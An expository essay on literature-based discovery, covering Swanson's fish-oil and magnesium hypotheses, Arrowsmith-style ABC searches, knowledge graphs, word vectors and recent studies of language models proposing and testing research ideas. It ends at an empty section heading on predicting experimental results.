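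A computer that processed a million pairs of findings a second would finish in about six days, but most of its output would be worthless. For example, the melting point of an alloy and the nesting habits of a gull together imply nothing new. Even when two findings share a term, combining them may produce a result that is obvious or false.

Good pairs are hard to pick out because they are so rare. Suppose one pair in a million is worth pursuing, or 500,000 out of 500 billion. A filter that keeps 99% of the good pairs and only 1% of the bad ones would leave 495,000 good pairs among about 5 billion bad ones, or roughly one in 10,000. For half of the remaining pairs to be good, the filter could keep only about one bad pair in a million. The true share of good pairs is unknown, but any search for something rare runs into this problem.

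A good enough checker can make even a poor source of ideas productive. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke rejects the argument that language models cannot have new ideas because they recombine what they were trained on, since people also recombine what they have read and experienced. But he is unimpressed by research systems that attach a checker to a language model. He says that if someone connected a random number generator to a program that tests for primes, it would be unfair to credit the generator with inventing new primes.

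Blind guessing soon finds a hundred-digit prime because about one in every 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. Working computer programs are far rarer among random strings of characters, and FunSearch could not have improved its packing rules in a million rounds if its language model had proposed random strings. When the space of possible answers is large enough, much of the selection happens in generating good proposals, before any are checked.

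Li and colleagues describe the checker's contribution by adding an outside signal S to the inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about X that the signal adds to the data. Their examples of such signals include proof checkers, software tests and fixed judges. A signal helps only when there are varied attempts to select from, as with the copying in Henrich's model. Zenil and colleagues, who favour a rival approach based on searching for short programs, argue that models now produce candidates so easily that the bottleneck is deciding which ones to keep.

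Only some outside signals add information that reasoning alone could not supply. A proof checker saves work and catches mistakes, but it applies rules that a reasoner with the axioms could apply too, so it would add no information for a reasoner with unlimited time. A laboratory measurement can give even that reasoner new information. Zenil and colleagues draw the same distinction between working out what existing evidence implies and adding to the evidence.

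### When the evidence cannot decide

Sometimes the available evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose everything in print fits equally well with the hypothesis that swallowed arginine raises somatomedin C and the hypothesis that the body breaks down too much of it first for that to happen. Studies that infused arginine straight into the blood cannot distinguish between the two, because infusion bypasses digestion.

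Bayes' rule shows how evidence E should change the odds between hypotheses A and B:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The final fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If it is equally probable under both, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In that case, rereading the papers or giving them to a more capable model won't change the odds either.

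Now suppose researchers give volunteers arginine to swallow. If the first hypothesis is right, the chance of seeing a rise in somatomedin C is 0.9. If the second is right, it is 0.3, because levels may also rise for other reasons. Starting from even odds, a rise makes the odds 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1, in favour of the first hypothesis, so its probability is 75%. If there is no rise, the odds become 0.1/0.7, or 1 to 7, and the probability falls to 12.5%. On average, the trial removes only about 0.3 bits of the initial one bit of uncertainty, but three independent trials that all showed a rise would take the probability to about 96%.

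Known facts often can't settle questions about cause and effect. Zenil and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations. If records show that people who sleep badly drink more coffee, coffee may be keeping them awake, or tiredness may be making them drink it. Either explanation can fit all the records, however many people they cover. To tell which is right, researchers could randomly assign who drinks coffee and compare how people sleep, or look for other information, such as whether the coffee drinking or the bad sleep came first.

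A preference for simple explanations can also favour one hypothesis, but it changes the odds before the evidence comes in. Zenil and colleagues, who recommend such a preference, caution against treating it as a source of observations about the world. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact, may require no new data.

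It can be hard to tell whether two hypotheses fit the existing evidence equally well, because nobody may have worked out what one of them implies about a published measurement. Einstein did this kind of work when he showed that general relativity accounted for a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Such a calculation can favor one hypothesis without a new experiment. Until someone does it, it may be unclear whether choosing between the hypotheses requires more reasoning or a new measurement.

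## Does the published literature hold findings nobody has noticed?

In 1986 Don Swanson proposed, based on other people's medical papers, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. He was not a physician and had done no experiments on the disease. In Raynaud's, cold or emotional upset makes small blood vessels, usually in the fingers, tighten until blood stops flowing. *EpiphaNet*, an article about a search tool for biomedical researchers, recounts that Swanson read a few reports of Raynaud's patients whose blood was unusually thick and whose red cells were less flexible than normal. Other reports, which did not mention Raynaud's, found that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clump together readily in Raynaud's patients, and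 EPA, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduces the clumping.

Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's and similar blood changes. As far as he could tell, nobody had published the connection. Eugene Garfield, who founded the company behind the Science Citation Index, writes in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994) that Swanson used the index to check this. The index lists the papers that cite any given paper. Swanson then studied both sets of papers to see whether the idea made medical sense.

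Luck and personal interest also played a part. Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, writes that Swanson found the connection by accident and only afterwards looked for others like it. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on automating hypotheses, he had Raynaud's himself and frequent migraines, the subject of his next proposal.

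### What the trials found

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned each patient to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor assessors knew which. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying illness, the cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another illness did not benefit.

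In his letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson cited the trial as support for his approach. The trial supports his hypothesis, though not strongly. The rise from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes is a change within the fish-oil group, not a comparison with the olive-oil group. The trial reports a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9, but an exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.16. If fish oil did nothing, roughly one such trial in six would produce a difference at least as unlikely as this one. The doctors wanted to test fish oil because of its effects on how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may have thought of it without Swanson's paper.

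In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, after finding eleven indirect connections between the two. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity that moves across the brain's cortex and may play a part in migraine. Researchers had also used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, which is associated with migraine. If each connection had only a 10% chance of reflecting a real effect, and the connections were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. But they probably weren't independent, since several could depend on the same effect on nerves or blood vessels.

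By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had counted more than 12 research groups that had since found low magnesium in people with migraine or improvement in those who took supplements. Their count does not include any groups that looked and found nothing. Low magnesium in patients could also be a result of migraines rather than a cause. Two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996 had conflicting results on whether oral magnesium prevents attacks.

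Some of Swanson and Smalheiser's later cases concerned subjects that researchers had already connected. For example, there was evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug could instead worsen patients' mental function. A warning like this can be useful before a trial even if it later proves wrong.

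### The search as an algorithm

Swanson's reasoning became the ABC model. If some papers connect A with B, others connect B with C, and none connects A with C, then a link between A and C may be worth investigating. Literature-based discovery means searching for such links by reading papers systematically or automatically.

In a closed search, the user already suspects a link between A and C and wants to know what might explain it. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats the Raynaud's case as a closed search. The program collects single words and two-word phrases from the titles of papers on each subject, leaving out any paper that deals with both. It finds 4,554 terms for Raynaud's and 1,059 for fish oil. Only 27 terms appear in both lists, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon, and they include "blood viscosity" and "platelet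 aggregation".

An open search begins with only one subject. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with both kinds of search, and Aamot sets out how the original version carried out an open one:

1. Fetch the titles of all papers that have the starting term in the title.
2. List the words in those titles. Discard about 5,000 common words, along with any word that is rarer in these titles than in the database as a whole.
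3. Let the user strike out unsuitable words. The rest are the intermediate, or B, terms.
4. Fetch the titles that contain each B term, and extract words from them by the same rules. These are the candidates for the other end of the chain.
5. Rank the candidates by how many B terms connect them to the starting term.

Other programs rank the B terms too, so that the user can begin with the most promising. Gordon and Dumais, in *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, describe one measure that rewards words which are common in papers on the starting subject and rare elsewhere:

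weight = t × log(N/n)

Here t is the number of times the word occurs in papers on the starting subject, N is the number of records in the whole database, and n is the number of records that contain the word. In a database of 8 million records, a word that occurs 70 times in the Raynaud's papers and in only 80 records overall scores 70 × log₁₀(100,000), or 350. A word that occurs as often in the Raynaud's papers but in 800,000 records overall scores 70. Gordon and an earlier co-author, R. K. Lindsay, found that this measure led from Raynaud's to "blood" and from there to "blood viscosity".

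Getting from the B terms to fish oil is much harder without knowing the answer. Most medical concepts connect to most others within two steps, so an open search returns a large share of them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a 2004 paper by Jonathan Wren, ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, so a researcher testing the candidates in order would have gone through a thousand others before reaching Swanson's. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine.

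Better filters help, but they also discard useful terms. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that learned to discard unhelpful B terms and then kept only those of suitable types. Under one of its ranking rules, fish oil rose from 128th to 45th. The filters cut the number of B terms from 1,852 to 47, but they also cut the number of useful ones from 68 to 6. A connection that depended on one of the 62 discarded useful terms would have been lost.

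### Knowledge graphs and baricitinib

Many later systems store what they extract from papers in a knowledge graph, a network that links things such as drugs and diseases by the relations between them. The simplest way to build one is to link any two terms that appear in the same article. This loses the direction of an effect, so the graph would look the same whether fish oil thinned the blood or thickened it. Direction is easy to get wrong. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) accidentally reverses both facts in Swanson's case, saying that Raynaud's patients have thin blood and that fish oil is associated with thick blood.

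Other programs extract statements from sentences in the form subject, relation, object, such as "fish oil, reduces, blood viscosity". These statements form a graph, and a second program can learn which links tend to occur together and score each missing link. Kastrin and colleagues describe using this method in an earlier project to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They first used a language model to pick out the more accurate statements, then built the graph from them. Doctors can find the scores hard to interpret. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues suggest running a closed search on each proposed drug to find intermediate terms that might explain its score.

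The best-known success of this kind is baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI and their colleagues proposed it in the *Lancet* as a treatment for COVID-19. They had used a knowledge graph to look for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering cells. Existing data showed that baricitinib binds to AAK1, a protein involved in how cells take in outside material, including some viruses. The drug also dampens inflammation, which does much of the harm in severe cases. Doctors already prescribed it and knew a good deal about its dose and side effects, so trials could start quickly.

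The researchers could not tell from reading alone whether baricitinib would help patients, because a drug that restrains the immune system might have made the infection worse. Large randomised trials later found that it modestly reduced deaths among hospital patients. The trials did not establish that it worked by keeping the virus out of cells, since its effect on inflammation could explain the benefit. Researchers also had plausible reasons to try hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had hindered the virus in laboratory cells, but large trials found that it did not help hospital patients.

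### Word vectors and the search for materials

A program can also look for hidden connections without listing any B terms. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Gordon and Dumais tried this in the 1990s with 560 papers on Raynaud's. They made a table of which words appeared in which papers and compressed it until 100 numbers described each word. Two words that never appear together can still have similar vectors if both often appear with a third, which makes the method a kind of ABC search. Its list of the closest terms to "Raynaud's" largely matched the one Gordon and Lindsay had got by counting words. Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye note in *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* that the method had trouble finding fish oil.

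In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applied a newer method called Word2Vec to materials science. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes how they used 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 to compute a vector of 200 numbers for each of about 500,000 words, including chemical formulas. They gave the program no facts about chemistry, but some of what it learned from the text made physical sense. For example, when they subtracted the vector for the ferromagnetic alloy NiFe from the vector for "ferromagnetic" and added the vector for the antiferromagnetic alloy IrMn, they got roughly the vector for "antiferromagnetic".

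They used the vectors to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn a temperature difference into electricity. The program ranked every material by how closely its vector matched the vector for "thermoelectric". Some of the highest-ranked materials had probably never been described in print as thermoelectrics.

To test whether such rankings could predict later research, the researchers trained the program only on abstracts published before a given year, then checked what scientists studied afterwards. They repeated this for cut-off years from 2001 to 2018. On average, the 50 highest-ranked materials were eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because many materials are obviously unsuitable. The top 50 were only three times as likely to be studied as materials whose simulated electronic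 structure suggested that they might work. Three of the five materials ranked highest in 2009 gave positive thermoelectric measurements within about a decade.

These results show that old abstracts can help predict which materials scientists will study. They are weaker evidence that the program can find good materials, because scientists choose what to study partly from the same literature. The essay also argues that the method is less of a departure from word counting than it looks. Word2Vec vectors roughly summarise how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

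log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

For example, if one word occurs in 1 in 1,000 passages and another in 1 in 10,000, they would appear together by chance in 1 in 10 million. If they actually appear together in 1 in 100,000, that is 100 times as often as expected. This ratio measures how people write about materials, and it can reflect the materials themselves only as far as the papers are right about them.

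### How to tell whether a system works

For years, developers tested new systems mainly by trying to rediscover Swanson's results. Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that medical researchers had already checked much of his work, and that the only other standard developers had agreed on was expert opinion. But a developer who knows the answer can steer a program towards it, even without meaning to. Sebastian and colleagues point out that Lindsay and Gordon, in one attempt to get from migraine to magnesium, removed several highly ranked intermediate terms because they knew these would not lead to magnesium. In another attempt, a program treated "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as Mg, the symbol for magnesium. Because medical papers are full of doses in milligrams, the program found magnesium more easily than it should have.

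Time-split tests avoid choosing the answer in advance. Aamot describes the first systematic one in this field, which Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt published in 2009. They divided Medline, a large database of medical papers, at a cut-off date, ran several methods on the older papers and counted a suggestion as correct if its two terms appeared together in a later paper. The most precise method found 54% of the later connections, and 8.8% of its suggestions were correct. Another method found 88% of the connections, but only 2.3% of its suggestions were correct, so a user would have had to check about 44 suggestions for each correct one.

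Both error rates are hard to interpret. A time-split test counts a suggestion as a success if its two terms later appear together in a paper, even if the paper reports no relation between them or tested the relation and found nothing. It counts a correct suggestion as a failure if nobody has studied it yet. If Swanson had run such a test in 1986 and stopped it a year later, fish oil for Raynaud's would probably have counted as a mistake. The test therefore scores a system on how well it predicts what people will write about, which favours fashionable subjects over neglected ones.

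Even a true suggestion may be useless if it is obvious. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. A program might infer that similar steroids also help, which is probably true but would surprise no doctor. In general, the further a hypothesis is from what people already know, the more interesting it is and the less likely it is to be right. A system rewarded only for accuracy will therefore tend to give obvious answers. Smalheiser and colleagues would like programs to learn which suggestions users find interesting, but when they wrote, nobody had collected the user judgements this would require.

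### After forty years

Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that the main groups in the field have published about 25 specific hypotheses, some of which experiments have confirmed. Most came from people who build or study the tools, though a few independent biologists have used Arrowsmith in their own research. Their claim that the whole field of drug repurposing owes its strategy to literature-based discovery gives it too much credit, since doctors and drug companies have often found new uses for drugs by noticing unexpected effects in patients. Sildenafil, for instance, was being developed as a heart drug when trial volunteers reported erections, and it was later sold as Viagra.

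Few working scientists use the tools. Smalheiser and colleagues say this is partly because the programs are harder to use than an ordinary search engine and often don't explain why a suggestion is worth pursuing. Developers also tend to present their work to other specialists in information science rather than to the biologists who could test it. *EpiphaNet* adds that few studies have looked at how scientists use such tools.

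The programs have also searched only part of the literature. Most have used medical abstracts, which are free and come with standard subject headings. Aamot cites a study which found that 30–40% of the information in a section of a paper appears only in that section, so a program that reads only abstracts misses a great deal. Kastrin and colleagues write that the field still depends on standard vocabularies and on experts who check the results by hand. They expect language models to reduce the dependence on standard vocabularies, because the models can read ordinary prose from any subject.

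The ABC model covers only one of the things that Davies thought might lie unnoticed in publications. Smalheiser and colleagues point to case reports, in which doctors describe single patients. Several doctors may independently report the same unusual reaction to a drug, but in circumstances too different for a standard statistical analysis to combine their reports. Programs would need new methods to weigh them together.

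## How do language models turn papers into new ideas, and are the ideas good?

Language models don't need a standard vocabulary to process case reports and most other prose, and they have processed far more medical literature than Swanson did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorised nearly everything people know had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice when two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure.

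The economist Alex Tabarrok quotes the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and reports that Patel has received no good answers. Tabarrok joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but he has since become less sure.

Part of Patel's question is now out of date. FunSearch's packing rule was new to mathematicians, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) mentions later systems that developed more efficient ways to multiply matrices and proposed new uses for drugs. But people chose the problems for those systems, whereas Patel had in mind a model that notices a connection nobody asked about.

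### Why models might miss connections

Tabarrok's joke is about a real difficulty in knowing what to ask. A user who asks whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's already suspects a link, and nobody can ask about all 500 billion possible pairs of a million findings.

The essayist Gwern Branwen suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack the idle thinking that people do between tasks, when an idea about something else entirely may suddenly come to mind. A model works only when somebody gives it a prompt. He proposes a loop that would run in the background:

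1. Draw two stored facts or passages at random.
2. Ask a model for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared structure, a contradiction or a way to combine them.
3. Ask a critic model to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later draws can combine them with something else.

Because of the last step, the loop does not need to search groups of three. If two of three facts produce something interesting, the loop may later pair the result with the third. It would miss any group in which no pair is interesting by itself, but Branwen thinks such groups may be too rare to matter.

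From a loose comparison with the human brain, he guesses that this background work could cost up to 20 times as much as the tasks users request. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. Companies might instead run expensive daydreaming models to produce training data for cheaper ones.

The critic's accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. If one pair in a million is worth pursuing and each pair costs a tenth of a cent to process, finding each good pair costs about $1,000. But unless the critic rejects almost every bad pair, somebody will have to search the output for the few good ones.

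Branwen also offers a simpler explanation, which he thinks may be enough by itself. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its own thoughts. He compares this to amnesia that prevents new memories, and says he knows of nobody with that condition who produced major new work.

Notes can make up for some of this. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes notes on a research topic and revises them as new papers appear. For each of 50 machine learning topics, it started with notes on up to 48 older papers, then updated them over six two-month periods and wrote roughly three hypotheses in each period. Other models later compared the hypotheses with papers published after each period. About 5.8% matched a later paper, compared with 3.0% when a model received all the papers in a single prompt. The matching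 papers appeared 404 days later on average.

The improvement may not come from memory, because the single prompts were also far longer, and models can lose track of details in long texts. Both rates are low, roughly one hypothesis in 17 and one in 33. It is hard to say how low without hypotheses from human researchers for comparison.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way developers train models. He argues that models learn to give answers people already accept, whereas great scientists ask questions that others have not thought of or dared to ask. One result from Tao and colleagues seems to fit his argument. When several recent papers agreed, 3.8% of the hypotheses generated from them matched a later paper, compared with 0.8% when new evidence contradicted earlier findings. But a contradiction leaves a field with many possible next steps, so any one guess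 is less likely to match. Researchers may also take more than a year or two to follow up a hypothesis that challenges what most of them believe, even if it is right.

### Predicting the next paper

If training is the problem, a different kind of training should help. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict a paper's main idea from two earlier papers it builds on. For example, one earlier paper might show that neural networks can pick promising actions, and another that a program can improve by playing against itself. The model would then have to predict AlphaGo's combination of the two.

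The researchers collected 17,839 papers. From each paper's citations, a language model picked two earlier papers whose ideas the later paper combined, then explained the combination. A second model rewrote the explanation to remove references to the later paper, and this version became the correct answer. The model in training received only summaries of the two earlier papers.

The model wrote eight candidate ideas for each pair of summaries. A judge model scored them from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea, and training then made the higher-scoring ideas more probable. All 10,335 training examples came from research on language and computing from before July 2023. The 7,504 test examples came from later papers in eight fields, including economics, physics and biology.

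Before this training, the small model scored 4.75 on average, which on the judge's scale means an idea on the right topic that misses the paper's main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, scored 35% higher than Gemini, which would put it at about 6.4. Its lead was almost the same (34%) on test examples whose source papers had not appeared in training. Training the model only to copy the correct answers helped slightly.

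Two doctoral students scored 60 of the ideas, and their scores broadly agreed with the judge's (correlation 0.76). The July 2023 cut-off applies only to the extra training. The underlying model, Qwen3-4B, came out in 2025, so its original training text may have included some of the test papers. But it scored only 4.75 before the extra training, so memory of those papers alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

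The results partly support Wolf, since a new training target achieved what a larger model did not. But the target was still an answer that other researchers had later published, so a better idea that nobody pursued would have scored badly. GIANTS also leaves out much of the search, because the model receives two papers that somebody has already combined successfully. A field with 10,000 papers has about 50 million possible pairs.

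### Theories from a hundred papers

Theorizer, the system described in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, searches for papers itself and draws on many more of them. Given a question, such as how memory affects the performance of AI agents, it finds up to 100 papers. It designs a form for the facts a theory would need, such as the task, the kind of memory, and the results with and without it. A cheap model fills in the form for each paper. Another model reads all the forms, proposes theories and revises them. A theory usually contains one or two laws, such as "A increases B", with the conditions under which each should hold and the evidence for it.

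The researchers asked 100 questions about AI and produced 2,856 theories. Some came from papers and others from the model's memory alone, and the instructions asked for either accuracy or novelty. To test the theories, a model turned each law into about five predictions and specified what comparison a paper would need to report to count as a test. It then searched papers from July to December 2025, after the system's reading had stopped. For each prediction, the researchers calculated

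supported share = supporting papers / (supporting papers + contradicting papers)

With instructions to be accurate, the average supported share was 90% for laws drawn from papers and 88% for laws drawn from memory. With instructions to be novel, it was 61% with papers and 34% from memory. Reading papers therefore helped mainly with unusual claims, and it cost nearly seven times as much as working from memory.

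However, few of the unusual claims had been tested. Only 16% of the novel laws drawn from papers and 4% of those from memory had even one relevant later paper, so the 34% figure comes from 34 laws. The model was overconfident about the novel laws, predicting that 67–76% would hold. The 90% figure is probably too high as well, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Language models also wrote the predictions and judged the papers, so their mistakes could affect every figure.

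### Borrowing from distant fields

Theorizer looks for papers on the subject of the question, but a useful method may come from a field with a different vocabulary. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) try to find such methods by looking for problems with the same structure. They use a theory of analogy from cognitive science, in which relations carry over between subjects but the properties of individual things do not. For example, an electron can be like a planet because it moves around something, even though it isn't large or rocky.

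One method uses a language model to find solutions in other fields. The model first lists the main objects in a problem and the relations between them, then looks for a problem in another field with matching relations. For example, it matched a cancer drug spreading from an implant with a chemical leaking from an underground tank. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through an uneven material while other processes carry it away. The model then searches the other field for a solution, which in this case was software that engineers use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

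The researchers tested the use of analogies on 50 biomedical problems with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compared it with simply asking for a solution and with asking for one from another field without an analogy. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many different answers a set contains. Sets of 150 answers to the same problem scored 5.8 with the simple request, 8.3 with the request for a solution from another field, and about 16 with analogies.

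A judge model with access to related papers rated 50–69% of the solutions found by analogy as novel, depending on which model produced them. The figures were 22–38% for solutions found by looking in other fields without an analogy and 2–9% for those from the simple request. Human judges compared solutions from the two methods that used other fields and found the analogy-based one more novel 78% of the time. They considered 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable.

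The researchers also tested one promising solution to each of four problems. One problem was predicting how different cell lines respond to a drug. Existing programs tend to reduce these differences to an average response. The model compared the cells to consumers who react differently to the same economic policy, and suggested a method from economics that treats a population as several hidden groups. Adding this method to an existing program reduced the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, with little change in the accuracy of the averages.

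Another solution came from chess, where the value of a piece depends on its square. The researchers used the same principle to predict the properties of short strands of genetic material, in which a pattern's effect depends on its position. The resulting method improved on a simple standard one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

These are real improvements on stored data, made without new experiments. But they do not show that the analogies were responsible, because the researchers compared the solutions with published methods, not with solutions a model suggested without an analogy. And because one promising idea was chosen per problem, the results do not show how often the others would have worked.

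### What reviewers thought of the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from people with ideas from a machine. All the ideas proposed new ways to prompt language models, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal for $300 and the chance of a bonus. A system based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet found related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and removed near-duplicates. It then ran a tournament in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two proposals.

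A model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small check experts did no better than chance at telling which ones people had written. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could easily explain both differences.

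The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with an idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the models' ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from experts.

Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst ideas, the other group agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The most accurate AI judge reached 53%. Those judges date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but Branwen's loop needs a far more reliable critic. Ideas that a person selected from the model's output scored higher on every measure than those the model selected itself, although some of the differences were small.

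### What happened when people tried them

In the follow-up study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out the proposals. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from a topic they had chosen, without revealing whether a human or an AI had written it. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They each spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running tests on language models and reporting the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the main method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

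| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance. Most of them are significant if each of the 181 reviews is treated as separate evidence. However, reviews of the same project are not independent, so the more cautious reading is better.

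Before the ideas were tested, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the tests showed a significant improvement. Once the tests were done, reviewers could judge the results. For instance, an AI-generated proposal called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers also noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measures, which they had seldom mentioned when reading only the proposals.

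Some of the AI's plans were also unrealistic. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which had helped make the idea seem exciting. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, and none of the human ideas did. The gap remained when the researchers left out those six.

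Reviewers' optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because the human ideas had also benefited from it and mostly kept their scores. The selection method may have contributed, since the machine chose its ideas from a large pool by how good they looked on paper, which favours proposals that look better than they are. In the first study, reviewers' overall scores were closely related to excitement and hardly at all to feasibility, so an ambitious plan could do well even if it was hard to carry out. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since the methods had not changed. Perhaps a method looks more familiar once somebody has turned it into working code.

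Both studies used a 2024 model and covered only ideas about prompting, so they don't show how newer models would do or how ideas in other subjects would turn out. The rule against changing the main method also makes the test stricter than normal research, where people often fix a failing idea by changing it.

### Repetition and false novelty

In the first study, the model wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The share of repeats grew as it wrote more. Theorizer also soon produced almost nothing but duplicates when it relied only on what its model had learned in training, but it repeated itself less when it was given papers.

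Even when ideas differ, they may follow the same pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. One of the models then sorted the models' ideas and the human ideas from the published papers by type. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ones. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23–39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

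The instructions may have caused some of this, because they told the models to look for gaps across the papers they received. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and researchers could have reshaped them as results came in. Still, the pattern appeared in all nine models. Ideas that fit it aren't necessarily superficial. The sorting model rated ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 about as highly as the human ideas for identifying a specific obstacle. Models seem to be good at the kind of connection Swanson looked for, while people more often explain something puzzling, measure something or find out where a method fails.

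False novelty, where an idea seems new only because the judge does not know the earlier work, is harder to measure. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews (27%) to argue that an idea was not new. This figure covers both human and machine ideas, so it is not an error rate for the machine. It also misses any earlier work the reviewers did not know about.

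Scores from AI judges are easier to collect but can mislead. *FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a network of research questions and solutions for ideas to combine. A results table lists its novelty score as 8.7 out of 10 under the heading "Expert ratings", but the text explains that a language model gave the ratings. The model rated three rival systems between 8.0 and 8.5. The human reviewers of the prompting ideas were much less impressed, although they were judging different proposals.

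## Can a model predict an experiment's result well enough to skip it?

People put a lot of work into testing research ideas for Si and colleagues, and a reliable forecast of the results would have saved much of it. People don't run an experiment when they are already certain of its result. A model that has learned from thousands of papers on similar experiments might predict results that people can't, and the existing literature could then replace some new measurements.

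### Tests in biology, chemistry and medicine

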